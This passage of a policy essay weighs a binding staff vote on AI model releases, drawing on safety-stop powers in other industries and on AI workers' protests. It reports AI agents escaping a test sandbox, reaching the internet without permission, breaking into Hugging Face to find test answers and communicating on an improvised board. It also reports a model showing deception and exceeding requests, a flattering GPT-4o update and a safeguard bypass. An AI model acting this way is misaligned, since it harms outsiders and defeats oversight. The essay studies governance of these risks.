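Four conditions might explain why some of these powers work better than others: clear criteria for stopping, protection from dismissal, quick review by an outsider, and a personal duty to act.

| Case | Clear criteria | Protection | Quick outside review | Personal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | No agreed temperature limit for the seals | Very little | None | Managers signed, not the engineers |
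| Deepwater Horizon | No standard for reading the test | Promised, but some feared reprisals | None | Shared by everyone on the rig |
| Boeing | Written safety rules | In law, but managers still influenced pay | By the FAA, whose managers sometimes overruled unit members | Yes |
| Sweden | Serious and immediate danger | Strong in law | Usually the same or the next day | No |
| European medicines | A written specification for each product | Limited | None needed, because the batch waits | Yes |

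Only the Swedish case has figures on how often employees used the power. The five cases come from different industries, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one condition, but they can show which conditions people have managed without and which were present but failed.

Clear criteria would have helped most on the Deepwater Horizon. If the companies had agreed beforehand that any unexplained rise in pressure meant a failed test, a junior worker could have stopped the job by reading a gauge, without having to out-argue experienced colleagues who had an explanation ready. Thiokol's engineers had the same problem because they were proposing a temperature limit the night before a launch, to people who wanted to go ahead.

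Criteria do not have to be so exact, though. Sweden's standard of "serious and immediate" danger is open to disagreement, but representatives still use the power. They can risk being wrong because an inspector will soon correct them. At Boeing, written rules did not prevent the pressure, and the employee who found that the 737 did not comply probably knew the rules well. An AI company could set some thresholds in advance, such as the share of attacks that may get past a model's safeguards. It would still need to let staff object to a danger that no threshold covers, or it would repeat the valsartan mistake.

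Employees need protection from more than dismissal. Boeing's unit members worried less about losing their jobs than about pay, promotion and assignments, and the Swedish focus groups mention quarrels with colleagues as well as insecure contracts. A manager can punish someone in all these ways without giving a reason. The experts who reviewed Boeing recommended finding out whether unit members would be safer if their company supervisors had no part in auditing them. AI staff would need similar distance between their vote and the people who set their pay, especially while they hold unvested shares. A secret ballot would also help, but only where many people vote, because if one named engineer must sign, everyone knows who refused.

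The Swedish inspectors seem to be the most useful feature in any of the five cases. A representative who is unsure can stop the work today, knowing that someone qualified will look at it by tomorrow. The employer usually loses a day or two rather than a month, so it has less reason to fight the system. A delay that short would have been enough in the Challenger case, because it would have given an outside engineer time to plot the missing flights on the chart.

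A fast review is of little use if the reviewer is too close to the company, as the FAA's private agreements with Boeing show. The reviewer must also be able to reach a decision quickly. A Swedish inspector can see a missing guard rail, but METR's study at Anthropic took 11 weeks. Within days, an outside reviewer of AI releases could probably decide only whether an objection was serious enough to justify a longer hold.

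A personal duty to act is not essential, because Swedish representatives have none. The union confederation LO's *Skyddsombudets rättigheter* stresses that the employer remains responsible for the work environment and that the representative only speaks for the workers. A duty is also not enough by itself, since Boeing's unit members had one and still ran into trouble. But it probably helps counter the temptation to keep quiet about a doubtful product, which is the safest choice for most employees. A Qualified Person who might lose the right to practise has a reason to speak up. On the Deepwater Horizon, everyone shared the responsibility to stop work, so each person could assume that somebody who understood the test better would do it.

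The cases also differ in what happens if nobody acts, which may matter as much as the four conditions. A batch of medicine stays in the warehouse until someone signs, so an unsure employee can wait. On the rig, work went on until someone interrupted it, and an unsure worker had to challenge the whole crew. Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position when NASA's managers in effect asked them to prove the launch was unsafe, instead of asking the company to prove it was safe.

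A staff vote could follow either pattern. If a model is released unless enough employees object, those who stay silent because they are busy, frightened or badly informed make release more likely. If it is held until enough employees approve, the same silence makes a hold more likely, which would mean fewer unsafe releases and more needless holds. Boeing's experience suggests that executives would then focus on getting the approvals. But a manager gains less by pressuring any one person when the decision depends on a hundred secret ballots than when it depends on one engineer's signature.

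## How AI company staff have used their influence so far

Staff at AI companies have signed open letters, resigned in protest and threatened to leave together. Most of this pressure has favoured caution. But the action backed by the largest share of a company's staff came at OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly all employees demanded that the board reinstate the chief executive it had dismissed. Many of them stood to make money if he returned.

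Staff's past use of their influence is the closest thing to evidence of how they would use a vote, but it is indirect because very few of their protests concerned a particular model. When employees' work has stopped a release, it has mostly been because bad test results reached executives through the usual reporting chain.

### Google's military contracts

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. Staff also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss how to protest, according to IPS Journal. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled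 out building AI for weapons.

The Maven protesters wanted restraint because they objected to the customer and to how the software would be used. They did not claim that it was faulty or that it could do something its makers had not foreseen. An engineer can refuse to work for the military and still be impatient to release a chatbot, so the protest shows that staff will act on behalf of strangers, but it shows little about how they would judge a model's risks.

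The signatories made up less than 5 percent of Google's workforce, and the company gave way without finding out what other staff thought. A minority that cares strongly about an issue can sometimes achieve more with a letter than with a vote, and this campaign might have lost a ballot of all staff.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and its employees had no power to stop the change. In April 2026 more than 600 of them asked Pichai to refuse all classified Pentagon work, far fewer than had signed in 2018. Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, so fear may explain part of the difference. Military work also helped persuade Google DeepMind's British staff to unionise.

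### Why OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, not to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. He returned that week, and most of the directors left.

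One explanation for the letter is loyalty, since many employees admired Altman and credited him with the company's success. Another is money. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in the newsletter Platformer, argues that most staff preferred an ordinary start-up whose commercial success would make their equity worth millions. A sale of staff shares valuing the company at about $86 billion was pending at the time, and it would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned.

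The third explanation is distrust of a decision that the board never properly explained. The signatories wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control future AI systems, publicly called for the board to resign. Six months later both men left OpenAI, and Leike said the company was neglecting safety. So at least some people who cared a great deal about safety sided with Altman that week.

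It is hard to say how much each motive counted. If money had been the main one, employees with little equity should have been less willing to sign, but more than 90 percent of the company signed, leaving too few non-signers for a comparison. Signing was also less risky than it looked, because Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Business Insider reported the following month that few employees had wanted to go there and that some had felt pressure to sign. Colleagues could see who had not signed, which they could not have done in a secret ballot.

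Safety was only part of the dispute. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety, and a law firm's review for OpenAI later reached much the same conclusion. But Helen Toner, another director who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The staff had not heard these accusations when they chose a side.

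The pressure therefore favoured commercial interests, whatever people intended. It also suggests that employees may turn against a cautious decision if nobody explains it to them. That would be a problem for a staff vote on a model that can help make biological weapons, because the most persuasive evidence for holding the model back might be too dangerous to show to hundreds of voters.

### The warnings and departures of 2024

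When Leike left in May 2024, he complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", as quoted in TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble*. A few other safety staff also left. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from talking about the risks their employers were creating. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

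The signatories were pushing for caution, but they wanted the freedom to speak and did not ask for a share in decisions. They still had little power as employees.

Platformer found the accusations thin. Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter, made only one specific complaint to the New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories could fairly reply that their contracts stopped them from saying more, but outsiders still had little to judge. Voters inside a company would have the same problem if a colleague who had found a fault could not describe it to them.

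The campaign led to some changes at OpenAI. After Vox reported on the exit agreements, the company said it was removing some of the more onerous terms, and it opened a hotline for anonymous concerns. There is no sign that the letter affected any model release.

Kokotajlo's conduct is better evidence of conviction than a signature. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. Someone willing to lose that much would very probably vote against a release he thought dangerous, but Kokotajlo left the company before he could have cast such a vote.

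Departures like his would shift a staff ballot toward release. Suppose 40 of 100 employees would vote to hold a model and 60 would vote to release it. If half of the cautious group resigns and the company does not replace them, the share in favour of a hold falls from 40 to 25 percent. The resignations would matter less under a rule that lets a few objections block a release, since 20 potential objectors would remain.

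People who fear advanced AI have since argued fiercely over whether worried employees should stay. The writer Scott Alexander criticises the view that worried employees should all quit and that careful companies should stop building even if others do not. He thinks the world will probably fail to agree on a pause, and that survival would then depend on having companies that take the problem seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people who quit major AI companies while raising the alarm do help, and that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. A binding vote would strengthen the case for staying, because an employee who resigned would give up a vote on releases as well as a job.

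### A petition that chief executives signed

On July 28, 2026, a week after news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories. The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work.

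Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the petition's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with their employer, which takes no courage and is poor evidence that they would be willing to defy it.

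Signing may have taken more courage at Meta. According to 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same day that predicting an AI apocalypse and centralising control was the more dangerous course. The same article mentions critics who suspected that leading companies wanted to rewrite the rules because they were losing their lead. That suspicion is difficult to test, but a slowdown that binds every company puts each of them at much less of a disadvantage than stopping alone.

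The petition is therefore compatible with voting for almost any release. The signatories explain that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the petition that nobody is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A person who holds either view could approve a release and also campaign for a treaty without contradiction.

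### A resignation that colleagues applauded

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. His posts about the decision reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

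According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone, which is an argument against leaving it to either their executives or their employees.

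Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He gave up a lot of money by not waiting, so his pressure towards caution came at a personal cost.

Several colleagues supported Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Anthropic paused new releases at the end of November, but no public evidence connects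 that decision to Coxon.

Someone can put the chance of disaster at 10 percent and still go on building AI, so a frightened employee will not necessarily vote to hold a model. The vote depends on how much a hold would reduce the danger. Suppose an employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if the company releases its model and at 9.9 percent if it doesn't, because a rival will soon release something similar. The hold would then reduce the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction could still be well worth having when billions of lives are at stake, but an employee who also hopes the model will help cure diseases, or keep a careful company in the lead, might reasonably disagree.

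### Influence over OpenAI's politics, and three dismissals

Researchers seem to have influenced OpenAI's lobbying more than its models. In 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), employees say they helped turn the company away from resisting regulation.

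The researchers may be taking too much credit. OpenAI said that what it saw in its own technology ultimately determined its positions. People close to the AI companies also told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and now regarded some regulation as inevitable. But one source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That person had no reason to flatter them, so they probably did push the company somewhat towards caution.

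Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. As with Project Maven, the pressure was mainly about who should use AI and for what.

A small group of staff held this influence. Curi attributes it to a severe shortage of top researchers, some of whom have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and could easily find another employer. An equal vote for all staff would shift some of that power from them to colleagues who are easier to replace. Whether releases became safer would depend on which group was more cautious, and the public record is almost entirely about the top researchers.

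On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. It did not name them, but the Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had recently written publicly about AI safety. Three weeks before the announcement, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

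OpenAI fired three safety researchers who allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed policy violations, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct. None of this shows that OpenAI punished them for their opinions. Any AI company has to protect its secrets, even from well-meaning outsiders.

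The dismissals could nevertheless make other employees more careful about whom they consult. If staff could lose their jobs for showing test results to an independent specialist, they would have to base their votes on whatever the company chose to tell them. A voting rule would need to specify which outsiders staff may consult and what staff may show them.

### When staff have affected a release

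In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its Astra model that it had planned to launch in October, because employees had tested it and found faults. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also tended to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal evaluations had also led OpenAI to slow the release of the original Astra in August (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

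Neither case involved a petition or a threat to leave. The staff supplied the evidence and their superiors agreed with it, so a vote might have changed nothing. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also a modest commercial sacrifice, because customers dislike a model that ignores instructions and OpenAI had another to offer. It launched GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price, the day after confirming the cancellation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. A staff vote would not answer that objection, since the decision would stay inside the company.

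Executives have been more willing to overrule staff whose concerns were not backed by test scores. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because formal tests and a trial with users had gone well. The new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that the launch was the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block future launches, even when the numbers looked good.

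In 2023, before Google released its chatbot Bard, one employee wrote on an internal forum that it was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Bloomberg reported that a senior manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready, though she said the decision was not hers alone. Google released Bard and labelled it an experiment.

A veto for the testers would probably have prevented the GPT-4o mistake and delayed Bard. But journalists and companies write about ignored warnings mainly when the product turns out badly. Employees must also have objected to models that then caused no trouble, and a veto would have let them hold up those releases needlessly.

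Employees have also pushed for releases that executives opposed. Around 2020, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two Google researchers, built a chatbot and wanted to let the public use it. Executives refused several times because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released chatbots to the public. Parents later sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children.

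In that case the executives were cautious, and the people who knew the technology best were the most eager to release it. Working closely with the model may have helped these staff see how useful it would be, and they were right that the public wanted chatbots. But working closely with it evidently did not make them more worried about the risks than their managers were.

### From open letters to secret ballots

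The table sets out which way each of the main actions pointed and what taking part could cost.

| Action | Pointed towards | Likely cost of taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Google letter on Maven, 2018 | Restraint in military work | Low for most signatories; about a dozen gave up their jobs |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Commerce in effect, from mixed motives | Low, because Microsoft had offered jobs; refusing may have cost more |
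| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | Caution | Possible damage to a career and, for some, the risk of losing shares |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Caution by all companies together | Almost nothing at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Caution | A job and valuable stock options |
| Pressure on OpenAI's politics, 2026 | More regulation | Low for researchers who are hard to replace |

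People who sign letters are not typical of their colleagues. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it went public, so even if everyone who signed the 2026 petition had worked there, they would have made up only 22 percent of its staff. Some of the others may have agreed without signing, and some may have thought the idea foolish. In a binding vote, the employees who didn't sign would usually decide the result.

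Signing a letter also carries less financial risk for staff than voting to hold a model. Engineers' signatures on a petition to the US government did not reduce the value of anyone's shares, whereas a hold might delay revenue and lower the share price at once. The letters therefore probably make staff look more cautious than they would be in a ballot. Fear has the opposite effect, since an employee who is afraid to criticise a launch in public might vote against it in secret.

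The larger bias may come from who has a reason to protest. AI companies release models by default, so usually only employees who want to stop a launch need to write a letter. The exceptions came when someone interfered with commercial plans. When Google refused to release a chatbot, the employees who had invented it left to build their own. After OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, almost the entire staff threatened within days to follow him.

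The number of staff letters urging caution is a poor guide to how many employees would vote cautiously. A company could get a much better estimate by asking employees in a secret ballot before each release whether they would release the model. Anthropic already surveys some of its staff about what its models can do, and it could add this question.

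## What is different when the product is a general-purpose model

Refrigerators, aircraft and tablets each have a known purpose that their makers can test them for. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, and competes with similar models from other companies. A vote held only before public release would therefore miss some dangers, and others would come from a rival's model instead. The case for a staff vote is strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can take them back.

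| | Refrigerator | Aircraft | Batch of medicine | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as safe | Product standards | Certification rules | A written specification | No standard covers every use |
| Undoing a release | A recall, which reaches only some owners | Regulators can ground the fleet | A recall, but not of doses already taken | Hours if the company hosts the model; impossible for published weights |
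| Danger to outsiders before sale | Very small | Some, from test flights | Very small while the batch is in the warehouse | AI agents can break into other people's computers during tests |
| If the maker holds it back | Customers buy another brand | Airlines wait or buy from a rival that follows similar rules | Patients take another batch or drug | Users may find the same danger in a rival's model |
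| Government's part | Sets standards | Certifies each design | Licenses each product | In the United States, an unpublished framework and case-by-case pressure |
| Who develops the next one | Engineers | Engineers | Chemists and pharmacists | Staff and, increasingly, the company's own AI |

### Judging a product without a specification

A European Qualified Person compares a batch of medicine with its specification, and Boeing's unit members compare an aircraft with written rules. One trained person can usually make such a comparison, so a vote would add little. AI companies have no comparable document they can use to determine whether a model is safe.

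The dangers of a general-purpose model are too varied to fit one category. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an international report that sorts them into deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and effects on society such as mass job losses.

Rare faults are also hard to find before release. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault. If 1,000 employees each had 100 conversations with the model, the chance that any of them saw it would still be only about 10 percent. After release, 300 million people having one conversation a day would encounter it about 300 times daily. A refrigerator maker can find faults more easily because nearly all its customers use the product in the same way.

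More testing doesn't settle how much danger is acceptable. In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning of a way around the safeguards that kept users from the model's hacking abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed the technique worked in only one specific instance and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. Further tests could have shown how widely the technique worked, but not how large a gap in the safeguards the public should tolerate.

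Drug trials test a product on people who have the disease the company says it treats, but an AI developer cannot list every use of a general-purpose model. This weakens the comparison made by Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, who suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. The government's own benchmark, which Just Security considers a solid basis for reviewing models, covers only cybersecurity.

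The lack of a specification is a good reason to consult more people, because professional qualifications don't determine how much risk to accept. It is a weaker reason to consult only employees, since people outside the company would bear most of that risk. Employees would also have to defend an objection without a rule to point to, which was difficult for the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

### Hosted models and published weights

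Anthropic hosts its Claude models, so customers use them over the internet and never hold a copy. The order against Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12, and the company switched both models off for everyone that night. No recall of refrigerators or tablets could work so quickly. A hold on a hosted model is also easy to reverse. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access to Fable 5 had returned by July 1.

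Withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already done. Someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon still has them, and the company may not notice the misuse until much later. The company may also hesitate to withdraw the model. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and few executives would cut off that many customers over a suspicion.

Published weights are much harder to recall. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer's permission. Governments have had little success recalling software. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, points out that attempts to restrict encryption exports in the 1990s generally failed.

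In the earlier example, a gain of 1 and a loss of 99 gave a release threshold of 1 percent. If the company could prevent 95 percent of the damage by switching the model off in time, the loss would fall to about 5 and the threshold would rise to about 17 percent. It could therefore be reasonable for the company to host a model whose weights would be reckless to publish.

A voting rule can account for this by requiring a larger majority to publish a model's weights. Suppose 15 people vote, each approves 90 percent of safe models and 50 percent of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent.

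| Approvals needed out of 15 | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (a simple majority) | 50% | almost none |
| 10 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 11 | 6% | 1% |
| 12 | 2% | 6% |
| 13 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 14 | 0.05% | 45% |

If 10 of every 100 models are unsafe and an unsafe release is 99 times as bad as a needless hold, the best rule is to require 13 approvals out of 15. If the company can limit the damage by withdrawing the model, so that an unsafe release is only 5 times as bad, the best rule is to require 11. That suggests a majority of roughly three-quarters for a hosted model and nearly nine-tenths for published weights. Requiring 14 approvals would hold back almost half of all safe models and catch very few more unsafe ones.

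The exact fractions depend on invented numbers, but the direction should hold for any realistic ones. Requiring a large majority gives much less protection if all the voters rely on the same misleading report. It can also make a company too cautious if voters themselves hold published weights to a stricter standard, because the requirement already reflects the fact that nobody can recall them.

The same reasoning favours letting a fairly small minority suspend a hosted model for a few days. Customers would lose access, but the company could restore it once someone had checked the objection.

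### Harm before release

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents that were supposed to stay inside an isolated system got out and searched Hugging Face's computers for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) describes the more capable of the models involved as an internal research prototype it never intended to release, so no release vote would have covered it.

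GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched to the public that month, was also part of the test. A release vote on Sol might not have helped either, because voters would have judged the version with its normal safeguards, while the test used a version that OpenAI had made less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

Employees had chances to step in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. About a month later, on June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

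This counts against the idea that employees will be cautious whenever they have the power to be. But the on-call staff's decision was not a workforce vote, and they may not have known what the other team had seen. Like the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, they could have stopped the work but apparently misjudged the danger. A clear instruction to stop any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission would probably have helped more than a vote.

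Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. Both companies said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios.

Aircraft and medicines can also do harm before they go on sale, but test pilots know the risk, and drug trial volunteers agree to take part. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's experiment. An outsider who can be hurt by a test has as much at stake in the decision to run it as a customer has in the decision to release the model.

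A staff vote would cover these dangers only if employees had a say over the internal use of new models and the riskiest kinds of test. A company runs too many tests for staff to vote on each one, but they could vote on the rules for a type of test, such as whether agents may attempt real attacks and what must happen if an agent escapes.

The US government's arrangements have the same gap. They let the government access a model during the month before outside partners receive it, so they don't cover a prototype that was never meant for release. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has called for "greater visibility into internal deployments" and mandatory incident reporting. Outside investigators would help most where employees have already seen a warning and decided it was harmless.

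### When users move to a rival

If a refrigerator maker holds back a faulty model, its customers buy another brand, which probably doesn't have the fault. Holding back an AI model can prevent less harm, because users may switch to a rival's model that has much the same dangerous abilities.

Anthropic said that the technique used on Fable 5 could draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it was objecting to an order against its own product, but the claim was specific enough for others to check.

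Let *d* be the expected harm per user from the company's own model, *r* the expected harm per user from the rival's, and *s* the share of users who would switch. A hold lowers the total harm, at least at first, if

*s* × *r* < *d*.

| Situation | Share who switch | Rival's danger per user, compared with the company's | Effect of the hold on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is equally dangerous | 70% | the same | 30% lower |
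| The rival has weaker safeguards | 70% | twice as high | 40% higher |
| The rival mostly lacks the dangerous ability | 70% | one-tenth | 93% lower |
| Determined attackers, equally dangerous rival | 100% | the same | no change |

Losing customers to an equally dangerous rival makes a hold on a release less effective, and completely ineffective against attackers who will use whatever model works, but it does not make the hold harmful. A hold does harm when enough people move to a model that is clearly more dangerous.

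The formula leaves out later effects. A rival with more customers earns more money, which it can spend on building stronger models sooner. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, warned in June that American limits on releases threatened to slow US innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory in developing and selling models abroad. A two-week hold is unlikely to have much of this effect, but a year-long one might.

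A hold can also give others time to prepare if the company is the only one whose model has a dangerous ability. A model that finds security flaws, for example, can go first to hospitals and banks so that they can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. A delay also helps if the company uses it to strengthen safeguards, or if rivals follow its example. A hold is worth very little if nobody uses the time and competitors catch up.

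In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Lovely answers the objection that rivals will simply take over military contracts that one company gives up. He argues that the rivals' employees have power too, and may not want their own work used in the same way. He also sees "immense power in examples and precedents". His argument would apply equally to a model held back by a staff vote.

Lovely's own history includes a counterexample, since Palantir took over Project Maven after Google gave it up. But employees sometimes act across companies. Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and over 100 at OpenAI signed the same letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Jointly holding back models is much harder than signing a letter, especially for companies in different countries.

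Competition therefore weakens the case for a vote at only one company and strengthens the case for votes at several. It also means that to decide whether to hold a release, staff would have to estimate how dangerous a competitor's model is and how many customers would leave. Many engineers know their own model well but lack the knowledge to make these estimates. Executives and sales staff may know more about the customers, but they also have more reason to exaggerate how many would leave.

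### Sharing the decision with the government

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary system for testing the most powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the system covers, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

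Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the end of June, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees about the plan in a memo, but they had no say in it.

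OpenAI agreed to the request but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". After further government testing, it launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given the launch a green light. A White House official replied, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that no permission was needed and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

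Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request was enough. Conner's argument is convincing as a description of the summer of 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, also describes power moving from the companies to the government. The legal basis is less secure, since export-control law is a strained fit for models that people use over the internet, according to an essay in Harvard Law Review.

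The government has not published the framework that resulted. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement made after a lawsuit. Boeing's unit members and Europe's Qualified Persons also share decisions with a state, but they can read the state's rules.

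A staff vote could still be useful alongside government review. If each stopped half of all unsafe models, and their mistakes were independent, a quarter of unsafe models would get through. Staff would add most on subjects that the government's benchmark does not measure, such as biological weapons. They would add less on hacking, where the deciding evidence may be classified, in which case most of them could not see it.

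Export controls could also take the vote away from some of the staff best qualified to cast it. The June order applied to every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. An engineer who is not allowed to use a model cannot say much about its faults. If abstentions had counted as approval, the government would have made a release easier to pass by excluding potential objectors.

Governments can press for fewer restrictions as well. In February Anthropic refused Pentagon terms that allowed its models to be used "for any lawful purpose", and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about how customers could use the models rather than whether to release them, but it shows that a company can lose government business by refusing the government's terms.

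If that refusal had come from a binding staff vote, Anthropic's executives could not have given way. Officials might then have seen less point in threatening them. Or they might have punished the company harder, and employees who saw contracts disappear might have voted differently the next time. The government's role probably makes a staff vote less decisive, but not pointless.

### When AI does the staff's work

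Unlike refrigerators, AI models increasingly build their successors. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the new code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). By September, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

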